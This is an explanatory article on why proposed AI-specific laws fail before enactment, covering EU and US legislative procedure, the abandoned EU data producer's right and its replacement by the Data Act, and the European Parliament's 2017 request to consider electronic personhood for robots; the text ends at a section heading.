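# Why proposed AI-specific laws are abandoned before enactment

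## How a proposed law is adopted or dropped

Since 2017, officials and legislators in Europe, North America and Asia have proposed AI-specific laws, many of which never took effect. Three of the best known come from the European Union. In January 2017 the European Commission, the EU's executive, suggested a "data producer's right", a property-like right to machine-generated data. A month later the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", themselves liable for damage they cause. In September 2022 the Commission formally proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems prove their claims in court.

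All three were AI-specific regimes, meaning legal rules written for AI, robots or the data they run on, rather than general law that courts apply to them. In each case the proposers believed they had found a legal gap, meaning a harm that existing law does not remedy or an interest that has no protected holder. Machine data seemed to have no owner, a robot might cause an accident for which no human was at fault, and a victim could not look inside the system that had injured her. "Abandoned" here describes any such regime that its backers or opponents dropped before it became law, even if it never became a formal bill.

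### Rights, persons and liability

An exclusive right, such as a patent or copyright, allows its holder to stop everyone else from using something. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a stranger who obtains a copy of the information it covers is usually free to use it. When a subject fits neither patent nor copyright law, legislators sometimes create a sui generis right (Latin for "of its own kind"), as the EU did for databases in 1996. The data producer's right was considered as another sui generis right.

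Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Adults and companies both have it, so the robot proposal was less strange legally than press coverage made it sound.

Non-contractual liability, or tort, is the duty to compensate someone for harm where no contract between the parties governs it. For example, a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no contract with the firm that runs it. Under fault liability, she must prove that the firm breached a duty of care, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove a breach, but she must still prove that the robot caused her injury. Under a presumption of causation, the court treats the causal link as proved unless the defendant disproves it. The AI Liability Directive kept fault liability and relied on a presumption of this kind.

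### The European route

With few exceptions, EU legislation starts with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must then agree on the same text. The proposal is usually for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which sets a result that each state must achieve through its own law.

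Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the steps for adopting EU laws. Parliament votes first, and if the Council accepts Parliament's version, it becomes law. Otherwise, the Council adopts its own version and sends it back to Parliament for a second reading, which has a three-month limit that either institution can extend by one month. If Parliament takes no decision in that time, the Council's version becomes law. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, to amend or reject it. If the two institutions still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks to agree on a joint text, and the proposal is dropped if it fails.

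Few proposed EU laws fail in conciliation. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, conciliation has become the exception, and in the 2019–2024 term lawmakers agreed on every file by early in the second reading. They do most of the bargaining in trilogues, informal meetings of negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. A proposal is most vulnerable at first reading, which has no time limit. It can stay there for years without being voted down, and it does not lapse when Parliament's term ends. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) lists more than thirty files, including the AI Liability Directive and a proposal on public access to documents that dates from 2008.

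Parliament cannot start this process alone. Under Article 225 (European Union, 2016), a majority of its members may request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Such a request is one form of own-initiative resolution, a parliamentary text that asks the Commission to propose a law but has no legal force of its own. According to an article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, Parliament used Article 225 in 25 cases during the 2019–2024 term, and the arrangement works fairly well. But the European Parliament has complained that most of its requests between 2011 and 2019 led to no suitable proposal. It made the electronic personhood request during that earlier period.

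The European Commission and European Parliament signed a revised agreement governing their relations in April 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026). The text, annexed to Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026), obliges the Commission to answer Parliament's request for a law within three months. The Commission should then propose one within a year or include it in its next annual programme, and must give Parliament detailed reasons if it does neither. Parliament still cannot force the Commission to propose a law. Even so, the Council objected to the closer relationship and threatened to go to court, though Andrew Duff, in Verfassungsblog's *Testing “Mutual Sincere Cooperation”* (2026), thought it unlikely to do so.

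### The power to withdraw

The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, although no treaty article expressly provides for this. Article 293(2) states only that the Commission may alter its proposal as long as the Council has not acted. Poptcheva (2015), writing for Parliament's research service, noted that the power to withdraw was controversial. The Court of Justice of the EU clarified its scope in *Council v Commission* (2015), case C-409/13.

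The dispute concerned emergency finance for countries outside the EU. In 2011 the Commission proposed a framework under which it would approve each package itself, because passing a separate law for every loan took months. Parliament and the Council wanted to keep legislating case by case, and by April 2013 they had agreed in principle to write that into the text. The Commission warned them in several meetings that it might withdraw the proposal. It did so on 8 May 2013, reportedly the day the other two expected to finalize their agreement. The Council sued, and ten member states joined the case on its side.

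The Council accepted that the Commission could properly withdraw a proposal if events had made it pointless, if a long lack of progress suggested it would fail, or if all the institutions agreed to the withdrawal. It argued that a power to withdraw proposals in other cases would give the Commission a veto over elected lawmakers. The Commission replied that because it alone decides whether to propose a law, it must also decide whether to withdraw the proposal.

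The judges largely sided with the Commission. They held that its power to propose a law includes the power to withdraw the proposal until the Council has acted, but that this is not a veto. The Commission must tell Parliament and the Council why it is withdrawing a proposal and, if challenged, support its reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments". The other institutions can ask the Court to annul the decision. The Commission may withdraw a proposal if planned amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose, provided it has first taken the lawmakers' concerns seriously. The proposal in this case was meant to save time, and legislating case by case would have brought back the delay, so the judges upheld the withdrawal.

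The procedural condition is easy to meet. Peers (2015), a scholar of EU law, observed that the Commission need only announce its intentions in a trilogue or a Council working party. The facts of the case support him, since the withdrawal letter contained no grounds beyond a treaty article and the Court accepted the earlier oral warnings instead.

It is less certain how far the substance of the ruling restrains the Commission. The Court approved one ground for withdrawal, the distortion of a proposal by amendment, and did not have to decide whether deadlock is enough. The Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive because of deadlock, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Council had conceded in its 2015 argument that a long stall could justify withdrawal, which would have made it awkward for the Council to sue. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), expected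 the judges to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

Under the 2026 agreement, the responsible Commissioner must now come and discuss a planned withdrawal if a parliamentary committee asks. The Commission must explain a withdrawal in detail beforehand only if Parliament has voted on the proposal at first reading, which it never did on the AI Liability Directive. The agreement also requires each new Commission to review all pending proposals and either confirm or withdraw them, so a stalled proposal is most at risk of withdrawal just after a change of Commission. Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024 and announced ten weeks later that it planned to withdraw the liability directive.

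### The American route

In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so ideas become formal legislative text far more easily than in the European Union. The bill then goes to a committee of the House of Representatives or the Senate, whose chair can stop it by never scheduling a vote. If it leaves committee, both chambers must pass identical wording, and opponents in the Senate can usually hold up a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate.

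The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or return it with objections. If he does nothing, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and prevented its return, in which case it fails. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto.

Each Congress lasts two years, and bills not enacted by the end lapse. To continue, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill in the next Congress and start again from the committee stage. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the AI bills pending in December 2026 have about a month left.

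State legislatures follow largely the same process, with a governor in place of the president, and they have written much of America's AI law. California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, passed both houses in August 2024. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and lawmakers often define them by the computing power used in training or by the developer's revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A two-thirds vote in each house could have overridden the veto, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. An enacted state law can still be preempted, meaning displaced by a federal law on the same matter.

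### Westminster parliaments

In the United Kingdom, Canada and other countries with parliaments on the British model, the government normally commands the lower house and controls most of its timetable, so its bills rarely lose a vote. Those that fail usually run out of time, or the government never schedules time for them.

In Britain and Canada, a parliament sits in sessions, and a session ends with prorogation, a formal closure on the prime minister's advice. Bills still in progress then lapse, but the British House of Commons can vote to carry a government bill over into the next session, and the Canadian House can vote to restore one at the stage it had reached. Neither option is available when Parliament is dissolved before a general election. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger privacy bill, was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament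 prorogued in January 2025. An election followed that spring before anyone revived the bill.

### Five ways to be dropped

| What happens | Who ends it | What reasons they owe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea not pursued | The body that floated it | None | EU data producer's right |
| Request not followed | European Commission | An explanation to Parliament | Electronic personhood |
| Proposal withdrawn | European Commission | Grounds that can stand up in court | AI Liability Directive |
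| Bill lapsed | Nobody in particular; the session or term runs out | None | Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
| Bill vetoed | President or governor | Objections sent back to the legislature | California's SB 1047 |

These endings leave different evidence. A governor signs a veto message and can be held to it. When a bill lapses, there may be no document explaining why the government did not move faster, and an official who lets an idea drop need not admit it.

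### Political, doctrinal and industry explanations

Explanations for why proposed AI-specific laws are abandoned fall into three kinds. Political explanations attribute the failure to timing. An election intervenes, new leaders have other priorities, or lawmakers cannot agree, and a bill fails that might have passed two years earlier. Doctrinal explanations focus on the law itself. Existing rules may already have covered the problem, or the new legal concept may have been unworkable because nobody could settle who would hold the right or pay the damages. Industry explanations focus on companies' financial interests. Companies lobby against a burden, or a bill divides them because it would enrich some firms at the expense of others, and it ends up without a strong sponsor.

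The AI Liability Directive shows how hard it can be to separate political reasons for dropping a law from doctrinal ones. The Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement", which is a political reason. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Parliament's internal market committee considered the measure premature and unnecessary, which is a largely doctrinal reason. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, a news report from the privacy profession's association, mentions both the lack of agreement and the technology industry's push for simpler rules. These explanations can all be true, since companies may use law professors' arguments to lobby governments that already had doubts.

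Official reasons for dropping a proposal are weak evidence on their own, since whoever drops it has reason to give the least embarrassing explanation. Related measures that passed are better evidence, because they faced many of the same lawmakers and lobbyists. The Commission published the AI Liability Directive in parallel with its revision of the Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Parliament and the Council adopted the revision in 2024, and it now expressly covers software. General hostility to holding technology companies liable is therefore a poor explanation for the AI Liability Directive's failure. Disagreement over national fault rules is still a plausible explanation, since Frattone notes that EU states have long struggled to reach consensus in that area.

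## The EU data producer's right, 2014–2023

The data producer's right never became a bill. The European Commission suggested it in January 2017, invited comments, and had turned to other ideas by April 2018. The Data Act, which the Commission proposed in 2022, instead requires manufacturers to share machine-generated data that the right would have let a single party withhold.

### Who wanted a new right

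In July 2014 the Commission published a strategy for a "data-driven economy". It later valued that economy at €257 billion in 2014, or 1.85% of the EU's GDP, and forecast that it would reach €643 billion by 2020 if the EU put its laws in place in time. By then German lawyers were arguing over *Dateneigentum*, or data ownership, and some wanted a new property right.

The copyright scholar Hugenholtz (2017), in *Data Property*, traced the Commission's idea to apparent demands from the car industry and to Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner who ran digital policy until 2016. In an October 2016 newspaper article, Oettinger called data the gold of the future and asked whether the readings from a car's sensors belonged to the manufacturer, the car's owner, the sensor maker or nobody. He wanted EU rules to settle the question. Hugenholtz saw a fear that American companies would take the data's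 value, with Google's self-driving car as the usual example. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a research centre in Munich, reported that Germany's transport ministry was also considering a data ownership right for automated driving.

The Commission, by contrast, worried that companies shared too little data. Its 2017 staff working document, *Free flow of data and emerging issues of the European data economy* (SWD(2017) 2), cites a survey in which 78% of companies kept the generation and analysis of data in-house or with a subcontractor, and only 4% traded data with independent firms. Although an exclusive right lets its holder refuse everyone, the argument for it was that a firm will license data more readily if it can sue a stranger who gets hold of a copy, which a contract does not allow.

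### What existing law left out

The proposal concerned data that machines generate without direct human involvement, such as a tractor's log of engine temperatures. Three existing legal regimes might have covered such a log.

Copyright protects what a human author creates. The Court of Justice held in *Football Dataco* (2012) that a compilation of data qualifies only if someone made creative choices in selecting or arranging it, however much skill and labour went into it. A thermometer's second-by-second readings involve no such choices. Even when a compilation qualifies, copyright covers only its structure, so a rival may still copy the figures.

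The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Commission staff doubted that a single machine reading would have any commercial value, though a whole dataset might. A firm that shares its data without safeguards loses the protection, which is a problem when several companies need the same readings to do their work.

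The database right of 1996 came closest to protecting machine-generated data. It allows anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. In 2004, in disputes over horse-racing and football fixture lists, the Court of Justice ruled that the investment must go into collecting existing material, not creating data. It was unclear whether sensor readings were collected or created. Hugenholtz thought that satellite readings were probably observed, and so collected, whereas an airline's computer-generated timetable was created. In any case, the contents must be arranged in a systematic or methodical way, which he thought ruled out raw readings.

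There was a legal gap in the narrow sense that nobody held a right to raw readings as such. The lack of this right did not necessarily harm anyone, and most of the later criticism focused on that point.

### The Commission's design

The staff document accompanied a shorter policy paper, published the same day, that listed the right as one of six options. The others were guidance on contracts, technical tools for identifying and exchanging data, default contract rules, access for public bodies and scientists, and a duty to give other firms access for a fee. Much of the right's design followed earlier work by Zech, a law professor at the University of Basel. He examined the Commission's version in *Building a European Data Economy* (2017).

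Commission staff sketched two versions of the data producer's right. The first was an exclusive right that would let the holder use the data, license it, and claim damages from anyone who used it without permission.

The alternative was a set of purely defensive rights, modelled on trade secret law. Nobody would own the data, but whoever lawfully held it in practice could sue anyone who misappropriated it. A court could forbid further use, keep products built on the data off the market, and award damages. The drafters considered making this protection depend on the holder's own technical precautions. They also saw that defensive rights would entrench the existing distribution of control over data, even if it was unfair or inefficient.

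Either right would have covered only non-personal or anonymised data, since people's control over their personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. It would also have covered only the code, which the document calls the "syntactic" level, and not its meaning, the "semantic" level. If a sensor recorded 23% soil moisture at six in the morning, the right would attach to the file containing that reading and not to the fact that the soil was that wet. According to Zech's earlier work, running statistics on someone else's file would need permission, but taking the same measurement independently would not. The Commission hoped this would avoid what its staff called a "super-IP right".

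Deciding who counted as the "producer" was harder. The staff document proposed looking at who had invested in creating the data, but acknowledged that this usually included both the manufacturer, which develops the sensor-equipped machine, and the operator, which pays to buy or lease it. In that case, they might hold the right jointly unless they agreed otherwise. The shorter policy paper gave the right to the owner or long-term user of the device.

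The right would also have had exceptions. If the user held it, the manufacturer would still need the data to improve its products and, under German law, to meet its duty to monitor them once sold. Public bodies might need access for statistics, city planning or environmental protection, and publicly funded scientists might need it for research. Private firms might also need some of the data, such as smart-meter readings for balancing the electricity grid. Zech accepted most of these exceptions but objected to free use by the manufacturer for general product development. He argued that its competitors would like the data for the same purpose and should not have to pay for what the manufacturer gets free.

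### A leased tractor

Agriculture was one of the Commission's examples, and a tractor shows where the allocation fails. A farmer might lease one for five years, during which its sensors record engine temperature, fuel use, position and soil moisture, and send the readings to the maker's server. The maker wants the readings to help it build better engines, the farmer wants them to plan her planting and compare the tractor with others, and an independent repair firm wants the fault codes.

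The farmer holds the right under the policy paper's rule because she is a long-term user. If she had hired the tractor for two weeks at harvest, the right would presumably have stayed with the leasing company, even though it took no part in working the field. The Commission did not specify how long a user had to use a machine to count as long-term.

The investment test gives a less certain answer. The maker designed the sensors, and the farmer pays for them through the lease. The economist Kerber noted in *Rights on Data* (2017) that a maker expecting to profit from the data may charge less for the machine, in which case the maker has invested in the data. Ownership would then depend on how the maker and farmer had settled the price, which outsiders cannot know. Under joint ownership, either party can block the repair firm if both must consent to a licence, and neither has an exclusive right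 in any useful sense if each can license alone.

The tractor might also pull a contractor's seed drill, with software combining readings from both machines into one map of the field. Zech saw no special legal problem where one can identify a single machine and the person who runs it at their own economic risk. But he accepted that this becomes increasingly difficult in networks of machines with different owners, and his main example was future traffic full of automated cars.

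The repair firm would do worst, because it neither owns nor operates the tractor and the listed exceptions did not mention repairers. The farmer could license the fault codes to the firm, but the codes are stored on the maker's server, and the farmer's right to permit their use would not by itself oblige the maker to hand over a copy. The firm could connect its own diagnostic device and record the same temperatures itself, unless the maker had locked the port.

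Finally, the maker could refuse the lease unless the farmer assigned the right back. Commission staff foresaw something like this. They cited the Coase theorem, an economic argument that it matters little who first holds a right if people can trade it freely and cheaply, and noted that bargaining power might decide who ended up with this one. A maker that acquired the right would keep control of the server and gain a legal claim against everyone else, including the farmer whose work produced the data.

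### The case against the right, and its defenders

Economists usually justify patents and copyright on the grounds that people would invent and write less if others could copy the result at once. Kerber (2016) argued, before the Commission published its proposal, that machine data does not have this problem. His *Rights on Data* argues further that although data can be expensive to collect, firms recover the cost because they control the data in practice, through encryption, contracts or keeping it in-house. They can also sell services based on the data instead of the data itself, as Google does with targeted advertising. Kerber was surprised that nobody in the debate had even claimed a general shortage of incentives. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, whom Hugenholtz cites, thought legal uncertainty about ownership might make data markets less efficient, but they too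 found no compelling economic case for intervening.

Defenders of the right also wanted to make data easier to trade, and Kerber took this argument more seriously. He reported that the few studies of European data markets found the main obstacles to be weak demand, incompatible formats, pricing problems and a lack of skilled staff, rather than ownership. But he allowed that if buyers regularly leaked data to third parties, and neither contracts nor tracing technology could prevent it, a right to sue those third parties might be worth having. The economic dispute therefore depended mainly on a question of fact, and nobody had evidence of such leakage. Kerber wanted far more research on data markets before anyone legislated.

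Kerber and Zech reached different conclusions but partly agreed about lock-in, meaning a customer's dependence on the manufacturer that holds her data. Kerber argued that the stronger party would make the weaker one sign over the right, as in the tractor lease. Zech agreed that the right would be ineffective if standard terms could remove it. He proposed combining it with a fairness review of contracts, including those between businesses, in which courts would use the law's allocation as the benchmark. Kerber doubted that courts would have clear enough criteria for this. He also pointed out that legislators can give farmers and repairers access to data without first making anyone its owner, as EU law already did for independent garages, which can demand repair information from carmakers.

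Hugenholtz attacked the distinction between code and meaning. A digital file usually corresponds exactly to its content, so nobody can copy one without the other. Footage shot on a digital camera is also machine-generated data, so the camera's owner might claim a right in every copy of a film that someone else produced. The new right could stop researchers from mining copyrighted texts that they may lawfully mine, unless legislators repeated every existing exception. Zech's distinction partly answers this, because the fact itself stays free for anyone who can measure it again. It helps little when nobody can repeat the measurement, as with last summer's soil moisture.

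The boundary with data protection law was also unclear. Much of what a car records relates to its driver, and so counts as personal data. The tractor's position log could reveal where an employee was all day. The new right would have started only once the data was anonymous, so a user might have owned only some of the data her machine produced. Zech thought excluding personal data was unnecessary in principle, since raw data has value whether or not it identifies someone. He suspected the Commission wanted to avoid reopening the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which had only recently passed after a long fight.

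The critics' best evidence was the database right. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* describes it as the blueprint for the 2017 proposal, and the two had similar origins, since legislators had created the database right out of fear that American firms would dominate the database industry. In 2005 the Commission reviewed the results and found no proven effect on database production. Hugenholtz recounts that production had grown considerably in the United States, where the Supreme Court had denied protection to databases that represent only hard work. The review offered four options, from repeal to no change, and the EU kept the right as it was. Removing an intellectual property right takes a new directive that orders every member state to abolish it, so a failed data producer's right would probably have been just as hard to remove. The American market differed from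 Europe's in many other ways, which limits the comparison, but the evidence still put the burden of proof on those who wanted a similar right.

Zech himself did not insist on the new right. He left its economic effects to further research and acknowledged that most comments seemed critical.

### Opposition and the consultation

European Commission staff knew of opposition to the right before they published their staff document, because a footnote in it lists those who advised against the right. The footnote names Kerber, the OECD, the Max Planck Institute and Plattform Industrie 4.0, a forum on digital manufacturing that German industry drives and the German government sponsors. *Data Ownership and Access to Data* (2016), the Max Planck Institute's position paper, found no economic justification for new exclusive rights in data and warned that they could hamper the data economy. Hugenholtz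 notes that the BDI, Germany's main industry federation, did not support a property right in data either.

German manufacturers opposed the right even though they were supposed to benefit from it, probably in part because of who would have held it. Most already controlled the data their machines sent back. The Commission's policy paper would have given the right to the customer, so a carmaker that had hoped to own its cars' data stood to lose. Consumer advocates were not keen either. *Data access and control in the area of connected devices*, a 2018 study published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued against any data ownership regime and recommended that legislators explore access rules instead.

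The public consultation closed on 26 April 2017. In its submission, which Zech quotes, the Max Planck Institute proposed an alternative, under which the user of a device would have a right to access its data that no contract could waive. She could analyse the data herself or hire someone else to do it, but she could not exclude others from using it.

A year later, the European Commission's *Towards a common European data space* (2018) reported that stakeholders agreed companies should share more data with each other, but generally did not favour a new "data ownership" type of right. Many thought the important question was how to organise access. They also considered existing law fit for purpose and thought it too early for general legislation on data sharing between businesses. They preferred guidance, model contract terms, and wider use of application programming interfaces, the standard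 connections through which one company's software can request data from another's.

The Commission went along with this. It published five principles for contracts about machine data, including that contracts should recognise that several parties help create the data, and that companies should let customers take their data elsewhere where possible. It also stressed that firms can reuse the same data without using it up, particularly for training AI. The other main idea in the January 2017 package did become law. In September 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation to stop member states from requiring companies to store non-personal data on their territory without good reason, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in November 2018.

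Later events suggest that the consultation did not end the data producer's right. The same respondents had opposed general legislation on data sharing, yet the Commission proposed such legislation in 2022, without an ownership right. The simplest explanation is that economic and legal criticism had convinced officials that ownership would not solve the problem, but they still worried about manufacturers' control. The Commission published no decision that would confirm this.

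Gangjee (2022) similarly concluded in *The Data Producer's Right*, subtitled an "instructive obituary", that the right had been defeated by the compelling arguments against it, although related ideas were still circulating in international policy discussions. According to the summary of the published chapter (2024), his main objections were that a new property right would have raised costs and strengthened those who already held the data. He preferred a commons, a pool of data that its members manage under shared rules, and thought the EU's turn to access rights did not go far enough.

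### The Data Act

The Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in late 2023. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, meaning devices that collect and can transmit data about their use or surroundings. It gives rights to the "user", meaning anyone who owns, rents or leases such a product.

The farmer with the leased tractor is now much better placed than under the 2017 design. She can get, free of charge, the readings that the maker can readily obtain. She can also tell the maker to send them to the repair firm, which may have to pay the maker reasonable compensation. The maker may use non-personal readings only under a contract with her. Her access right, which a lease term cannot take away, is very close to the one the Max Planck Institute proposed in 2017.

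Neither she nor the repair firm may use the data to develop a competing tractor. The maker can insist on confidentiality measures for trade secrets, and in exceptional cases can refuse to disclose them if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. Most small manufacturers are exempt from having to share data.

Article 43 provides that the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product within the scope of the Act. Without this rule, a maker might have argued that its server was a protected database and refused the farmer on that ground. The 2018 review of the database right had concluded that it did not systematically cover such data, but the European Commission noted at the time that occasional court cases had raised doubts. Article 43 changes little for data that a machine creates, since the Court's 2004 rulings already pointed the same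 way. Its practical effect is on sensor readings that a court might have treated as observed rather than created. The EU excluded machine data from the database right within seven years of suggesting that the right's logic be extended to such data.

### Has the right come back in a weaker form?

The 2017 policy paper described a right to use non-personal data and authorise its use, which would belong to the device's owner or long-term user. The Data Act gives much the same person a power that looks similar, because the maker may use the device's readings only if that person agrees by contract.

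| | Exclusive right (2017) | Defensive right (2017) | Data Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Owner or long-term user of the machine | Whoever lawfully holds the data in practice | Owner, renter or lessee of the machine |
| Whom it binds | Everyone | Anyone who misappropriates the data | The maker, and firms that receive data under the Act |
| Does the user get a copy? | Not automatically | No | Yes, free of charge |
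| Can the user sign it away? | Yes | She never had it | Not her access, but she can license the maker |

This only partly resembles the exclusive right. If a stranger finds a copy of the farmer's soil readings, the Data Act generally gives her no claim against him, whereas an owner could have sued. She can veto only one company's use of the data, and she may give up that veto without much thought, because the maker can put a broad licence into the lease. The Act does include a safeguard of the kind Zech wanted, which makes unfair terms about data non-binding when one business imposes them on another. This limits the worst terms, but a farmer who needs a tractor will probably still sign the lease.

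More of the defensive version survives. If a firm obtains data under the Data Act by deception, or uses it for an unauthorised purpose, the maker can require it to delete the data, pay compensation and, in serious cases, stop selling goods based on it. Commission staff listed nearly the same remedies in 2017. The Act combines them with a duty to share data, which addresses the drafters' own objection that defensive rights alone would entrench whoever already had control.

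In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Data Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. A maker could also refuse to disclose trade secrets if it showed a high risk that they would reach companies in countries with weaker protection. The Act allows public bodies to demand company data in cases of exceptional need, and the proposal would limit this to demands connected with a public emergency. Both changes would favour the companies that hold the data. The package kept the user's right of access and did not propose an exclusive right for anyone.

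## Electronic personhood for robots in the EU, 2015–2020

The European Commission came up with the data producer's right and then dropped it, but electronic personhood started in the European Parliament, which could only ask the Commission to consider it. The Commission never took it up, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### From draft report to resolution

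In January 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group to draft civil law rules for robots and AI. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text and steers it to a vote. She finished her draft, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), on 31 May 2016.

Delvaux believed there was a gap in the law on injuries caused by robots. Victims can usually claim if they can trace the accident to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, then in force, they could also claim from the producer, but only by proving that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the damage. A robot that learns from its own experience might do something that no maker, owner or user could have predicted. Delvaux concluded that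 the law needed rules on how a machine could itself be responsible, at least in part.

Her draft asked the Commission to propose those rules in a directive and listed options to explore when it assessed the likely effects. They included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, a public register of robots, and limited liability for makers and owners who paid into a fund. The last option was a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations".

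Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists 926 amendments to this file. Before Parliament voted on 16 February 2017, members had weakened most of what Delvaux wrote about the robot's own responsibility.

| | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic liability rule | Strict liability | Commission to choose between strict liability and "risk management" |
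| Effect of a robot's autonomy | Other parties become less responsible | Its trainer becomes more responsible |
| Purpose of the compensation fund | Covers uninsured damage; may also hold investments, donations and the robot's pay | Covers uninsured damage |
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations" | Only "in the long run"; must make good damage, with no mention of rights |

"Risk management" here means placing liability on whoever was best able to reduce the risk, whether or not that person was careless.

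The change on autonomy weakened the case for electronic persons the most. Under Delvaux's rule, the humans' share of responsibility shrank as the robot became more independent, and the robot was the obvious candidate to bear the rest. Parliament reversed the rule and added that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also deleted the text on the robot's investments and pay, which would have given the robot something like a bank account. The deletion left an incomplete sentence, which says the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation but gives no further purpose.

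Members fought more over other parts of Delvaux's proposal than over personhood. She had asked governments to consider a general basic income, and companies to disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots, but Parliament adopted neither request. After the vote she blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

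A few members did address electronic personality directly. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports the debate of 15 February, which Delvaux opened by assuring members that robots are not humans. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, objected that electronic personality and strict liability both shift responsibility away from the people who use robots. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, saw the status as a way to compensate victims when no human was fully responsible, according to the European Parliament's record of the sitting (2017).

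### The vote count

Published accounts give three different counts of Parliament's vote. *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), the summary in the European Parliament's procedure file, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe both give 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. *Delvaux report adopted* (2017), from the French bioethics news site Genethique, gives 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions.

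The last of these cannot be the final vote, because an Article 225 request then needed at least 376 votes. Of the other two, 396 to 123 is better supported, because two news services reported it at the time. Parltrack lists 28 recorded votes on the report, most of them on single paragraphs, so the summary in the procedure file probably gives the result of a different vote. The request passed on either count.

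### What Parliament asked for

Many people came to believe that the EU had made robots into persons, or was about to. The misunderstanding began with the draft, which Lincoln Daily News reported in 2016 under the headline *Europe's robots to become 'electronic persons'*. A month later, Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) pointed out that it was a draft report, not a bill, and that nobody would decide anything for years. The correction had little effect, and the day after the final vote, Genethique told its readers that members had voted to create a "legal identity" for robots.

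The European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) as an own-initiative resolution, which changed no one's legal position. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" six possible solutions as part of an impact assessment, the study that precedes a proposed law. Electronic personhood, in point (f), was the only one that Parliament put off to "the long run".

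In an annex, Parliament asked for the directive to include a common definition of smart robots, a register, compulsory insurance and a fund for uninsured cases. It did not ask for personhood there, so a directive that followed the annex exactly would not have made any robot a legal person.

### The company analogy

Because a company is a legal person, it pays its own debts, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. In return, the company must register, so anyone dealing with it can look up who runs it.

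Taken together, Parliament's options would have given a robot a structure much like a company's. A registration number would have linked each robot to a fund, and the register would have listed the fund's contributors and any limit on its liability for property damage. The contributors would have had limited liability, as shareholders do.

But a company also earns money, and its human directors can lose their positions or go to prison for the decisions they make. A robot has no directors, and a fine would not deter it. After Parliament removed the robot's pay from the plan, the robot would have owned only what people gave it.

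### A robot with no money

Suppose a delivery robot turns suddenly and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her hip. Her medical costs and lost wages come to €80,000. The robot is an electronic person, and the law makes it the only party that owes her anything. She sues it and wins, but its fund contains only €5,000, so she bears the other €75,000 herself. She cannot have the robot sold to make up the difference, because it still belongs to the delivery firm.

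Without the new status, she would have sued the delivery firm or the manufacturer. She might have lost, since she would have had to prove that the firm was careless or the robot defective, but if she had won, she would probably have received the full amount. With the status, her case is easier to prove, but she cannot collect the judgment.

Now suppose the law also requires €1 million of insurance for each robot. The insurer pays the €80,000, but the delivery firm has to buy the policy because the robot cannot. If the policy had covered the firm's own liability for its robots, the insurer would have paid the pedestrian the same amount and charged the firm about the same premium, so she gains nothing from the robot being a legal person.

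Without insurance, the firm does gain, because it keeps the earnings and risks only €5,000 a robot. It therefore has less reason to pay for better brakes. Companies can already try this by putting each robot into a separate subsidiary. Courts sometimes respond by holding the owners liable for the subsidiary's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

To prevent the worst outcome, paragraph 52 of Parliament's resolution would have barred any limit on damages, other than for property, imposed solely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Delvaux's draft was more explicit and would have capped only property claims at the limit of the fund. The pedestrian's claim is for personal injury, so she could presumably have pursued the people behind the robot for the remaining €75,000. The status would then have protected its sponsors only against claims for property damage.

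### Robot makers and the open letter

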